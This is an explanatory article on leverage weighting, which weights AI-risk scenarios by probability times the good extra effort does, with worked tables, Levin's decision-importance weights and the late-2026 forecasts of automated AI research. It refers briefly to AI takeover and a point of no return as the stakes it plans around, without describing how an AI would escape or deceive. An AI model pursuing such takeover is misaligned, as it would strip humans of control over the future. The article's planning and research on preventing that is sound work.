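# Leverage weighting: planning for the AI scenarios where effort counts most

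## What does it mean to plan for the scenarios where effort counts most?

Leverage weighting is a method of planning under uncertainty that weights each possible future by its probability times the good that extra effort would do there. Researchers and funders concerned about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to choose which futures to prepare for. Some of them conclude that most of their preparation should go to futures they think unlikely.

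American presidential campaigns reason in much the same way. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who gets the most votes there. The economist David Strömberg points out in *The Electoral College* (2024) that candidates can hope to shift a state's vote by only a few percent, so they lose little by skipping a state where one party has a large lead. In theory, a campaign should spend its time in states that are likely to both have a close vote and decide the national result. California and New York drew 12% and 10% of candidates' visits in 1976 but none in 2020, and campaigns now regularly ignore three-quarters of the states.

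Real campaigns keep close to the theory. Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, found a correlation of 0.9 between the visits his model recommends and the visits candidates actually made in 2000 and 2004. Advertising is similarly concentrated. Seven battleground states received $1.8 billion of the $2.6 billion that advertisers spent on the 2024 presidential race from Super Tuesday onward, according to MediaPost's *Democrats' Campaign Ad Spend 63% Higher Vs. Republicans' Since July*. Strategists buy airtime in Pennsylvania because the money will have mattered if the state decides the election. They aren't forecasting that it will, and quite possibly it won't, but money spent in California would be wasted in almost any election they can foresee.

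People who plan for AI risk rank scenarios. A scenario is one way the future might go, and some writers call it a "world". Planners mostly worry about AI takeover, in which humans lose control over the future to AI systems. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, even when the system is very capable.

Many of the scenarios differ in when advanced AI is developed. A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over when AI with a stated capability will arrive. Two forecasters may name different years only because they have different capabilities in mind. A common milestone is full automation of AI research, when AI systems do all the work of developing better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical test for a point close to it, which is whether a company would rather dismiss all its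 human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the best human team in the world and no AI. Progress could speed up sharply after that, so planners want to finish their preparations beforehand.

### A worked example

A planner considers two scenarios. In scenario A, AI systems take over AI research soon, when few people are ready for it. In scenario B, this happens much later, after governments and a far larger research field have had years to prepare. For illustration, the planner gives A a probability of 20% and B a probability of 80%. The planner's project is to have a small team write emergency safety plans for AI companies, using existing techniques. The project would cut the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points in A, say from 40% to 35%, and by half a point in B.

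| Scenario | Probability | Cut in risk if the scenario holds | Expected benefit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (soon) | 20% | 5 points | 1.0 point | 71% |
| B (later) | 80% | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 29% |
| Both | 100% | | 1.4 points | 100% |

A is a quarter as likely as B, but the project does ten times as much good there, so A supplies more of the expected benefit. This would hold even if the planner thought A much less likely. At a probability of 10%, A would still supply slightly more of the benefit than B, and the two would be equal only at about 9%.

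The third column shows leverage, the term Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill use in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) for the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario holds. Leverage commonly differs between scenarios for two reasons. The first is neglectedness, or how little effort others put into the problem. In B, many other people would have written good emergency plans anyway. The second is tractability, or how much progress a given amount of effort would make. A team that knows which companies and kinds of AI it has to deal with can write more useful plans than one guessing at the technology of 2045.

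Suppose the team has a month to improve its plans. Making them 10% more effective in A adds 0.1 points of expected benefit, while the same proportional gain in B adds 0.04. If the two improvements take about the same effort, the team should work on A until further gains there are more than two and a half times as hard to find as gains in B. In this sense, the unlikely scenario deserves most of the planning. But the 71% isn't a rule for dividing the team's time, or a reason to stop thinking about B.

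### Expected value and the single-scenario plan

Leverage weighting is consistent with ordinary expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The project's expected value is the 1.4 points at the foot of the table, and leverage weighting only shows which scenarios those points come from. A planner therefore doesn't have to choose between following leverage weighting and maximising expected value.

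The main mistake to avoid is picking one scenario, usually the likeliest or the one in the middle of the range, and planning as though it were certain. Suppose the planner has a second option, a programme that introduces undergraduates to AI safety. The students need years of training, so the programme does nothing in A, but it cuts the risk in B by 0.9 points. A planner who assumes B will choose the programme, because the emergency team cuts the risk there by only 0.5 points. Over both scenarios, however, the programme's expected benefit is only 0.72 points, compared with 1.4 for the emergency team, so the planner loses about half of the available benefit by assuming B.

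People easily make this mistake with timelines because it is easy to reduce a whole distribution to a single year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord used as an example the forecast held at the time by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that such AI would come within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord grouped the forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that assumed AI would arrive then would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong, and it would offer no protection if AI came sooner.

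Forecasts also change, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo joined Lifland and colleagues in predicting that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group, and his earlier forecast gave even odds of this happening before 2029. For a planner who accepts the new forecast, early AI is the likely case, so the argument from leverage no longer has to justify planning for an unlikely scenario. The argument still matters for planners who doubt the forecast, and for those deciding how much to save for later.

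### Credence and decision weight

The planner in the example now has two numbers for scenario A. The 20% is a credence, the probability a person gives to a scenario before asking what to do about it. The 71% is a decision weight, which is probability times leverage, rescaled so that the weights for all the scenarios add up to 100%. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages that sum to 100 across the scenarios. One participant in *When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put...*, a thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, described the rescaling as a way to make the weights look more like probabilities. This is convenient, but the result is not a forecast, so the planner should still answer 20% when asked how likely A is.

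Evidence about the pace of AI research changes both the credence and the decision weight, but a change in how much the work would help changes only the decision weight. Suppose a second team takes up emergency planning and does it well, so that the first team's work would now cut the risk in A by 1 point instead of 5. The credence stays at 20%, because nobody has learned anything about when AI research will be automated, but the decision weight on A falls from 71% to 33%.

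Some choices should depend only on how likely each scenario is. A participant in *When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put...* treated personal plans, such as whether to have children or how much to save for retirement, as a separate case. Someone saving for retirement gains nothing by giving extra weight to the scenarios where safety research would be most useful.

Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from confusing the two. In the Forethought essay, he writes that people who warn of AI transforming the world within a few years often mean that this is a real possibility and would matter enormously. Their critics reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, and both claims are true under Ord's own distribution.

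### Leverage depends on the action

Leverage depends on both the action and the scenario, so a scenario is "high-leverage" only with respect to a particular action. The emergency team has ten times more leverage in A than in B. The undergraduate programme has none in A, so its decision weight falls entirely on B, even though the scenarios and their probabilities are the same. If the programme were improved enough to cut the risk in B by 2 points, it would be worth 1.6 points in expectation, more than the emergency team. A planner who weights by leverage should then run the programme and think mainly about B, the later scenario.

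Which scenarios to plan for depends on the kind of work. Forethought judges outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if AI research is automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, because the students need time before they can contribute. Detailed plans built on existing techniques look best under the early date. The choice also depends on the kind of resource, so a researcher and a donor who agree on how likely each scenario is could still be right to plan for different decades. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced people who can start work on preventing takeover today should probably aim at early scenarios, while donors should aim closer to 2035, since it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully and quickly.

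A scenario in which no available action helps gets no weight, however likely it is. In a 2020 LessWrong thread, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence...*, Kokotajlo gave the example of a black hole heading for Earth. He said he was justified in acting as if there were none, because if there is one "we're pretty screwed anyway". He suggested that something similar might hold, to a lesser extent, for warning shots, meaning early and survivable AI accidents that alert the world. If the chance of success is 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, effort probably does more good in the scenarios that have them. This isn't certain, because leverage is the change that effort makes in the chance of success, and effort often, but not always, makes a bigger difference where that chance is higher.

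### Two uses, and how the argument spread

AI planners mainly apply the argument to two questions, when advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment will be. If advanced AI comes soon, few other people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work may count for more. Extra work on alignment changes little if the problem is so easy that developers will solve it anyway, or so hard that nobody can, so planners should plan for levels of difficulty in between.

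*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early version of the argument about dates. It calculated the value of a little extra work on a risk by multiplying the probability of facing that risk by the chance that the extra work would solve it. Cotton-Barratt compared human-level AI within 20 years with human-level AI 20 to 70 years away. His colleagues' median estimate made the early case only about a fifth as likely as the later one, but in his first model extra work on the early case was around three times as valuable, mainly because much less work would ever go into it. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work tomorrow, extra work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results.

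Much of the later discussion took place on forums. In a 2020 thread, Kokotajlo asked what, besides probability, should tilt plans towards early or late AI. The opening post of the other LessWrong thread, some years later, proposed giving extra weight to futures in which humanity succeeds at alignment. One reply objected that this favours the least dangerous futures, which hardly need help. It recommended weighting by "probability times leverage" instead, and said influence is greatest where the chance of disaster is close to 50%. Another reply compared this to voting, which matters most in a very close election.

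In January 2026, Taylor and MacAskill estimated leverage itself in what Forethought labelled a rough research note. They compared scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is. They also included a factor missing from the simple example, which is how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. They estimated that this value is roughly 30 to 50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone working to prevent takeover would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by a correspondingly larger amount. Taylor and MacAskill treated the figures as tentative, writing that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

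## How are probability and leverage combined?

To calculate decision weights, a planner starts with a list of scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover everything worth planning for. For each scenario s the planner estimates a probability, p(s), and the leverage, L(s), which is the gain from one more unit of effort if s turns out to be the real future. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain, and dividing that by the total for all the scenarios gives the decision weight, w(s):

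w(s) = p(s)L(s) / Σ p(t)L(t)

Σ means the sum over every scenario t, including s. For the emergency planners in the earlier example, A's weight is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.4), or 71%.

The calculation needs only the ratio between the leverages. A planner who can judge that a year of work would cut the risk of disaster ten times as much in one scenario as in the other doesn't need to know the size of either cut. But dividing by the total removes it from the result, and a planner needs the total to choose between projects. The weights alone couldn't have shown that the emergency team would do more good than the undergraduate programme.

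Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have paid far more attention to which AI timelines are likely than to which ones they could influence most. Delaney agrees that in theory a planner should add up an action's effects across all timelines, weighted by likelihood, but suggests a shortcut: plan for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which the forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. Delaney calls this very simplistic, and planners who use it are again relying on a single date, which the formula was meant to avoid, though that date is earlier than the median.

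### The gain from one more unit

L(s) is a marginal gain, the difference that the next unit of effort makes. The average gain, total benefit divided by total effort, is usually larger because people take the best opportunities first. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already put so much effort into it that a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

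Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers working on a risk adds 5 percentage points to the chance of avoiding disaster. Growing from one researcher to 100 then adds about 33 points, or a third of a point per person, but the 101st researcher adds only about 0.07 points. In a field with 1,000 researchers, one more adds about 0.007. A planner deciding where to send one new person should compare what that person would add in each field, which differs by a factor of ten, rather than the average per researcher, which differs by a factor of less than seven.

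Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, where each doubling of work brings the same gain, because nobody knew, even to within several powers of ten, how hard the safety problem was. The marginal gain is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. The threefold advantage that his first model gave to early work is the product of three median estimates from his colleagues. They estimated that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case because people can see more clearly what it requires, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. The product of these estimates is 3.3.

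Cotton-Barratt warned that the result depended quite a bit on the assumption about returns. If marginal gains were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and early and later work would be almost exactly equally valuable.

When x is uncertain, the right method is to average 1/x, as Cotton-Barratt notes. Suppose an early scenario is equally likely to have 100 researchers or 1,000. A planner who uses the average number of researchers, 550, will underestimate the leverage by a factor of three, because nearly all of the expected gain comes from the possibility that the field stays small.

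### From weights to budgets

A decision weight applies to the next unit of effort, so it can't determine how to divide a large budget. Suppose scenarios A and B again have probabilities of 20% and 80%, with 100 researchers working on problems specific to A and 1,000 on problems specific to B. Each doubling of either group adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success in that scenario. One more researcher has ten times as much leverage in A as in B, so the weights are again 71% and 29%.

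A funder who can hire more researchers should assign the first ones to A. Each added researcher makes the next one slightly less useful there, and once A has 250 researchers, one more adds as much expected benefit in B as in A. From then on, the funder should assign four researchers to B for each one assigned to A.

| New researchers | Sent to A | Sent to B | A's share of the new researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
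| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 320 | 680 | 32% |

The funder starts with a weight of 71% on A in all three cases, but 71% is never the right share. With 200 or 1,000 new researchers, the whole field ends up divided 20 to 80, which matches the probabilities. A's initial weight was high only because the field had neglected A more than its low probability justified, and the extra weight disappears as the funder corrects this. Differences in tractability would last longer. If each doubling did twice as much good in A as in B, A should end up with a third of all the researchers.

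### Decision importance

In June 2026 Trevor Levin, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, put numbers into a version of the formula in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Multiplier, the newsletter by the funder's AI staff. Levin thinks planners spend too much time asking when AI will reach a given capability. Levin argues that they should ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, and treat the answer as a distribution over many years.

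Levin calls this a distribution of "decision importance". People have probably made some of the important decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after the development of AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Someone who treats the arrival of a capability as a deadline gives no value to work whose benefits come afterwards, although some of the most important decisions may come then too.

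For the shares, Levin relied on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had endorsed in a conversation "something like" 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. His forecasts of AI capabilities are earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, he gave about a 26% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His median was early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, when a leading AI company would lose less by dismissing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. If that happened before 2035, he expected AI to take about another 1.75 years to surpass top human experts across the board. Many important decisions could fall in that interval or after it, so expecting early automation is consistent with expecting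 later decisions.

Greenblatt's 15% is a share of importance rather than a probability, but Levin uses it where the formula has a probability and otherwise follows the same method. Levin multiplies the share before 2029 by 3, leaves the two middle periods alone and multiplies the share after 2036 by 1/3, arguing that early work is more neglected and easier to target. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which total 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest. Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

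The multipliers come from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin calls them a crude reuse of the median answers to a slightly different question and says they may well be "totally wrong". His only defense is that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as those for smaller ones. Both inputs are informal, one from a conversation and the other from a survey, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

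Greenblatt's shares also don't match Levin's multipliers, because the shares divide up calendar time, while Levin introduces the multipliers to compare "worlds" in which AI comes early or late. If AI comes in 2035, people will still have made some of the important decisions before 2029. Levin's method triples the weight of those decisions too, even though the wider world has plenty of time to get involved in that scenario.

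### A master's degree

Levin tests the method on someone who wants to work on AI policy and is considering a master's degree that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. The graduate would then have 40% more impact each year than someone who had gone straight into an entry-level job, until the advantage disappeared at the end of 2036.

If transformative AI comes at the end of 2033 and nothing counts after that, going straight to work and getting the degree first have equal impact. Going straight to work gives seven years of impact, and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the rate, which is also seven. When Levin's calculation uses a distribution of arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

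The degree's advantage is slightly clearer when the periods are weighted by decision importance. This calculation assumes that a person's impact in each period is proportional to the period's share, and that the whole share before 2029 falls in the two years of study. Someone who skips the degree gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The student gets nothing for the first period and 1.4 times the next two, or 1.4 × 45 = 63. The calculation omits the years after 2036 because they are the same for both.

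After the adjustment for leverage, skipping the degree is much better than taking it. The first period now counts for 45 instead of 15, so skipping the degree is worth 90, while taking it is still worth 63 (about 87 and 61 after rescaling). The degree would have to double the graduate's yearly impact to match skipping it, whereas an increase of a third would have been enough on the unadjusted shares.

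The multiplier of 3 is much larger than this result requires. With an early multiplier of m, skipping the degree is worth 15m + 45, which exceeds 63 when m is above 1.2. Skipping this particular degree is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks that policy work before 2029 will do at least a quarter more good than equally important work in the following years.

Small changes in the shares matter as much. If the share before 2029 rose from 15% to 18%, and the other periods shrank in proportion, the degree would lose even without a multiplier. Greenblatt's shares date from the first half of 2026, and a planner who has since moved towards the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues would probably change them by more than that.

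Levin will probably not return to his own master's degree after a four-year leave of absence, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. The 40% figure is invented, and a course that led to much more senior jobs could easily pass the higher bar. Ord reached a milder conclusion about slow projects in his Forethought essay. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Applying Levin's factor of 3 to the early case would raise its weight from 20% to 43% and leave the book with 57% of its value. Ord accepts that present neglect adds an extra multiplier for direct work, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about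 half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

### Other multipliers

Levin finds the arguments for larger and smaller ratios about equally good, so the rows below include some of each, all using Greenblatt's shares. The last two columns compare the job with the degree before rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change which one scores higher.

| Multipliers: before 2029, 2029–2036, after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Straight to work | Degree |
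|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 60 | 63 |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | 75 | 63 |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 90 | 63 |
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% | 120 | 63 |
| 1/3, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% | 50 | 63 |

Rounding makes the last two rows add up to 101%. With Levin's multipliers cut to 2 and 1/2, the period before 2029 still has the largest weight, but by so little that a planner could reasonably treat the four periods as roughly equal. Reversing the multipliers puts 71% of the weight on the years after 2036. Someone might reverse them if they expected to have far more money, knowledge or seniority by then. Greenblatt's shares are compatible with either extreme, so the conclusion that most planning should be for the next few years depends on the multipliers.

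The choice between the job and the degree is more stable than the weights. It depends on whether the early multiplier is above or below 1.2, and the multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect on it. Raising that multiplier from 1/3 to 1 would cut the early weight from 44% to 35%, but the job would still score 90 to the degree's 63. A planner can often save effort by finding the periods in which the options differ and estimating leverage only for those.

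### Counting the same advantage twice

Multiplying importance by leverage counts some factors twice if the two overlap. 80,000 Hours warns of this in informal comparisons of causes, where people rate each problem for scale, neglectedness and solvability. It avoids the overlap by defining the three so that their product is the good done by one extra person. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem, solvability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that one extra person represents. The number of people already working on the problem then affects only neglectedness. Someone who judges solvability by asking what one more person could achieve, and then adds a bonus because few people work on the problem, has counted the shortage of people twice.

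"Decision importance" can lead to a similar mistake. A decision in 2028 might seem important because much depends on it, or because so few people will be involved that one good adviser could change it. Only the second is a reason to expect high leverage. If Greenblatt had some of that leverage in mind when he put the early share at 15%, multiplying by 3 counts it twice. In the extreme case, where his shares already include everything in Levin's multipliers, the correct weights are the original 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%, and the degree is the better choice after all. Levin's adjusted figures would then treat early work as nine times as effective as work in the middle periods, rather than the three times he intended.

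Stakes can also affect the multipliers. Levin argues for a high early multiplier partly because he expects the situation to become less "on fire" as people find technical and political solutions. But if the danger is lower by 2035, less will depend on the decisions people make then, and Greenblatt may have already allowed for this when he chose the shares. The Multiplier post doesn't give the wording of the 2024 survey question, so readers can't check whether respondents were thinking about stakes, influence or both.

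Taylor and MacAskill's Forethought note avoids counting the value of the future twice by keeping probability separate and including that value in leverage. Their measure of leverage can safely be combined with a plain probability, which contains no judgement about stakes, but combining it with decision importance would probably double-count. A planner who uses credences should therefore include the stakes in L(s), while one who uses decision importance should estimate only how much difference an extra person would make to decisions of equal importance.

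## Does effort count for more if advanced AI comes soon?

Kokotajlo started his 2020 LessWrong thread because his timelines had been getting shorter, and he and his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He thought neglectedness might favour early scenarios, but was very unsure how it balanced against other considerations. During the discussion, he leaned towards giving early scenarios a bit more weight than his credences alone would justify.

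In 2026 Greenblatt went further in a comment on Ord's essay about broad timelines. He agreed that planners should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, but he thought most people should still focus on the early ones. He put about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expected work to have more leverage in early scenarios partly because they are neglected. His other reasons were that planners can aim their work better when less will have changed, that early scenarios are riskier and most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher, and that people think more practically about events that are close.

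How much extra leverage early scenarios need to outweigh later ones depends on what counts as early. Greenblatt gives scenarios within five years half of his probability, so any advantage in leverage gives them most of the decision weight. He gives scenarios within two and a half years only a quarter, so work in them must be more than three times as valuable as work in later scenarios to outweigh it. Levin's early multiplier is exactly 3, which would give the two groups equal weight.

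### Fewer people, for less time

In an early scenario, safety researchers have fewer years to work, and the field has less time to grow. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers and grows by 25% a year. If AI research is automated after three years, the field will have done about 3,800 person-years of work by then, compared with about 33,000 if automation takes ten years. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of work brings the same gain, one more person-year is worth almost nine times as much in the early scenario. If the field doesn't grow, it is still worth more than three times as much. If marginal gains fall only with the square root of total work, the advantage is about threefold with growth and less than twofold without.

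Delaney points out that the wider world isn't taking very seriously the possibility of a near-term intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The people who do therefore have unusual influence. That influence will shrink if they persuade others, so a planner should estimate how many people will be working on the problem by the deadline instead of counting those who work on it today.

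One answer in Kokotajlo's thread suggested that safety work would be scarce in both very early and very late scenarios. In the late ones, interest in AI might have collapsed for a while, and people who had warned about it might have lost their credibility. If so, scenarios in the middle would get the most safety work, and neglect would be a stronger reason to prioritize 2028 over 2038 than to prioritize 2028 over 2060.

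### Knowing what to plan for

Someone writing safety procedures for 2028 can assume that AI systems will work roughly as they do now and that many of the same people will be in charge. Delaney expects such planning to be much harder if advanced AI arrives late, perhaps through a new technical approach after a long slump, and thinks the balance of power between countries would also be less predictable.

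A forecast in the 2020 thread shows how quickly knowledge of the leading AI companies goes out of date. One participant claimed that "we" had a good idea which projects would build transformative AI if it came soon. When asked why it wouldn't be some other rich company, such as a social media or trading firm, the participant guessed that if it came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, 20% for DeepMind and 40% for everyone else. Those seven years end in 2027. Much of the latest evidence about automated AI research comes from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which falls in the 40% for everyone else. A planner who had built contacts only at OpenAI and DeepMind would have missed one of the most important companies, although some of those contacts might have moved there. Knowing the companies is a big advantage when planning one or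 two years ahead, but it helps much less over seven years.

Greenblatt expects planners to think more practically, with less cognitive bias, when they work towards something close. This seems plausible, but he doesn't estimate the benefit. Planners might also get some of it in a late scenario by writing down concrete dates, people and decisions.

### Access to the companies

Another argument in the thread was that people concerned about safety already worked at the leading AI projects, which seemed at least somewhat concerned too. If AI came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might be in charge. Kokotajlo added that AI was more likely to be built in Asia if it took longer, and that he had far more influence in the West.

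One participant replied that Kokotajlo's social influence looked negligible in both places. An individual's influence is such a small part of a country's total that one can easily rise while the other falls, just as national income is a poor guide to what one person will earn. The participant thought it more useful to ask whether their own small community, which they saw as "playing the long game", would gain or lose influence over time. Kokotajlo answered that only relative influence mattered. His ideas would have to reach someone important through a chain of acquaintances, and his chains were much shorter in the United States. For example, a former boss shared a house with a top researcher at OpenAI.

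Kokotajlo was right about the arithmetic. If his influence is tiny in both scenarios but ten times larger in one, the decision weights are the same as for a powerful person with the same ratio. The small size of his influence matters only when he compares this work with something else he could do. But the reply weakens his case, because it removes one of his reasons for thinking the ratio favours early scenarios. His remaining reason is his personal network, so a student without such contacts can't use the argument.

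People with access to a company may also be unable to change what it does. One reply to Greenblatt's 2026 comment claimed that employees of the leading AI companies have no power to make AI go well, because the companies exist to build it and can't choose to slow down. Another participant thought this was not entirely true. Access can at least produce information that outsiders couldn't otherwise get. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but kept the right to redact what METR published. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

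### More risk to remove

Delaney argues in discussing "firefighting" that a person who thinks the overall risk is quite low should expect much of it to lie in unusually early scenarios. Suppose a planner thinks an early scenario has a 20% chance of happening and a 30% risk of disaster if it happens, while the later scenario has a 5% risk. The overall risk is then 10%, and the early scenario accounts for 60% of it.

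| | Early scenario (20% likely) | Later scenario (80% likely) | Overall risk | Early share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planner | 30% risk | 5% risk | 10% | 60% |
| Pessimistic planner | 95% risk | 85% risk | 87% | 22% |

The pessimist in the second row can't reason this way, because if disaster is likely whenever advanced AI arrives, each scenario's share of the risk is almost proportional to its probability.

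Even for the optimist, the early scenario's 60% share of the danger can serve as its decision weight only if extra work removes the same fraction of the risk in both scenarios. If a project would remove a tenth of the risk in the later scenario but only a fiftieth in the early one, it would cut overall risk by 0.4 percentage points through the later scenario and 0.12 through the early one. The later scenario would then get 77% of the weight, even though most of the danger is in the early one. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his argument depends on his views about the risk and about which kinds of work have the most leverage.

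Some of the risk from advanced AI that comes soon may be hard to reduce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can take over their research, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If they are right, a two-year technical project may have almost no leverage in the most dangerous scenario, while work on a pause could have a lot if it has a realistic chance of success.

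Leverage must also fall towards zero if advanced AI comes very soon. A team that needs nine months to write an emergency plan and get a company to adopt it achieves nothing if the crisis comes in six. One participant in the 2020 thread expected to have little influence in extremely early scenarios and therefore planned for AI 4 to 25 years away. Delaney thinks people at frontier AI companies and in key government positions are an exception, and should focus more on very early scenarios because they could act at once.

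The deadline for useful work may come before the forecast arrival of advanced AI. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass that point during 2027. A planner should count the time from today to the last decision the work could influence, which for some projects will be much shorter than the time until the AI arrives.

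### Can work for late scenarios wait?

Delaney argues that it is easier to switch from early to late scenarios than the other way round. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by the early date, planners still have time to change their plans. A commenter on Delaney's post found this the most relevant argument, and said people should prepare for early scenarios now and for late ones afterwards, if they still can.

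A team of ten researchers might think advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 15. If they spend the first five years entirely on the early scenario, they put 50 person-years into it. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they have another ten years, or 100 person-years, for the late scenario. So they can't give the two scenarios equal effort, even if they ignore the late one for the first five years.

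This is a good reason to begin with the early scenario, but it largely repeats the argument from neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt's measure of total work already includes what researchers will do after the early date. A planner who has used that total to estimate leverage shouldn't give the early scenario extra weight on the grounds that late work can wait.

Waiting also does harm when the work has to happen in a fixed order or needs many years to grow. Delaney gives the example of building an AI safety community, which nobody can rush at the end. But starting later does little harm to research that ten people could finish in any two years. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early scenarios tends to remain useful in later ones, which would further reduce the downside of starting with the early ones.

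### The forecasts of November 2026

Most of the arguments so far came from people who thought early AI was possible but not the most likely case. Some of them changed their minds in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

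Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires research labour to speed up by much more than two times. AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so if faster work on algorithms alone has doubled overall progress, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The easier discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

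Cotra finds that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for this, because the published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the full report.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project hadn't expected an acceleration this large so soon. They attributed a 1.7x speedup to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. METR's report was the biggest reason they now forecast an automated AI researcher in 2027. They also estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

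The team's simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the automated researcher. A fuller model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, but gave later dates when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May. The methods share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from separate companies. The team published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

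Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Less than two weeks before METR's report, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

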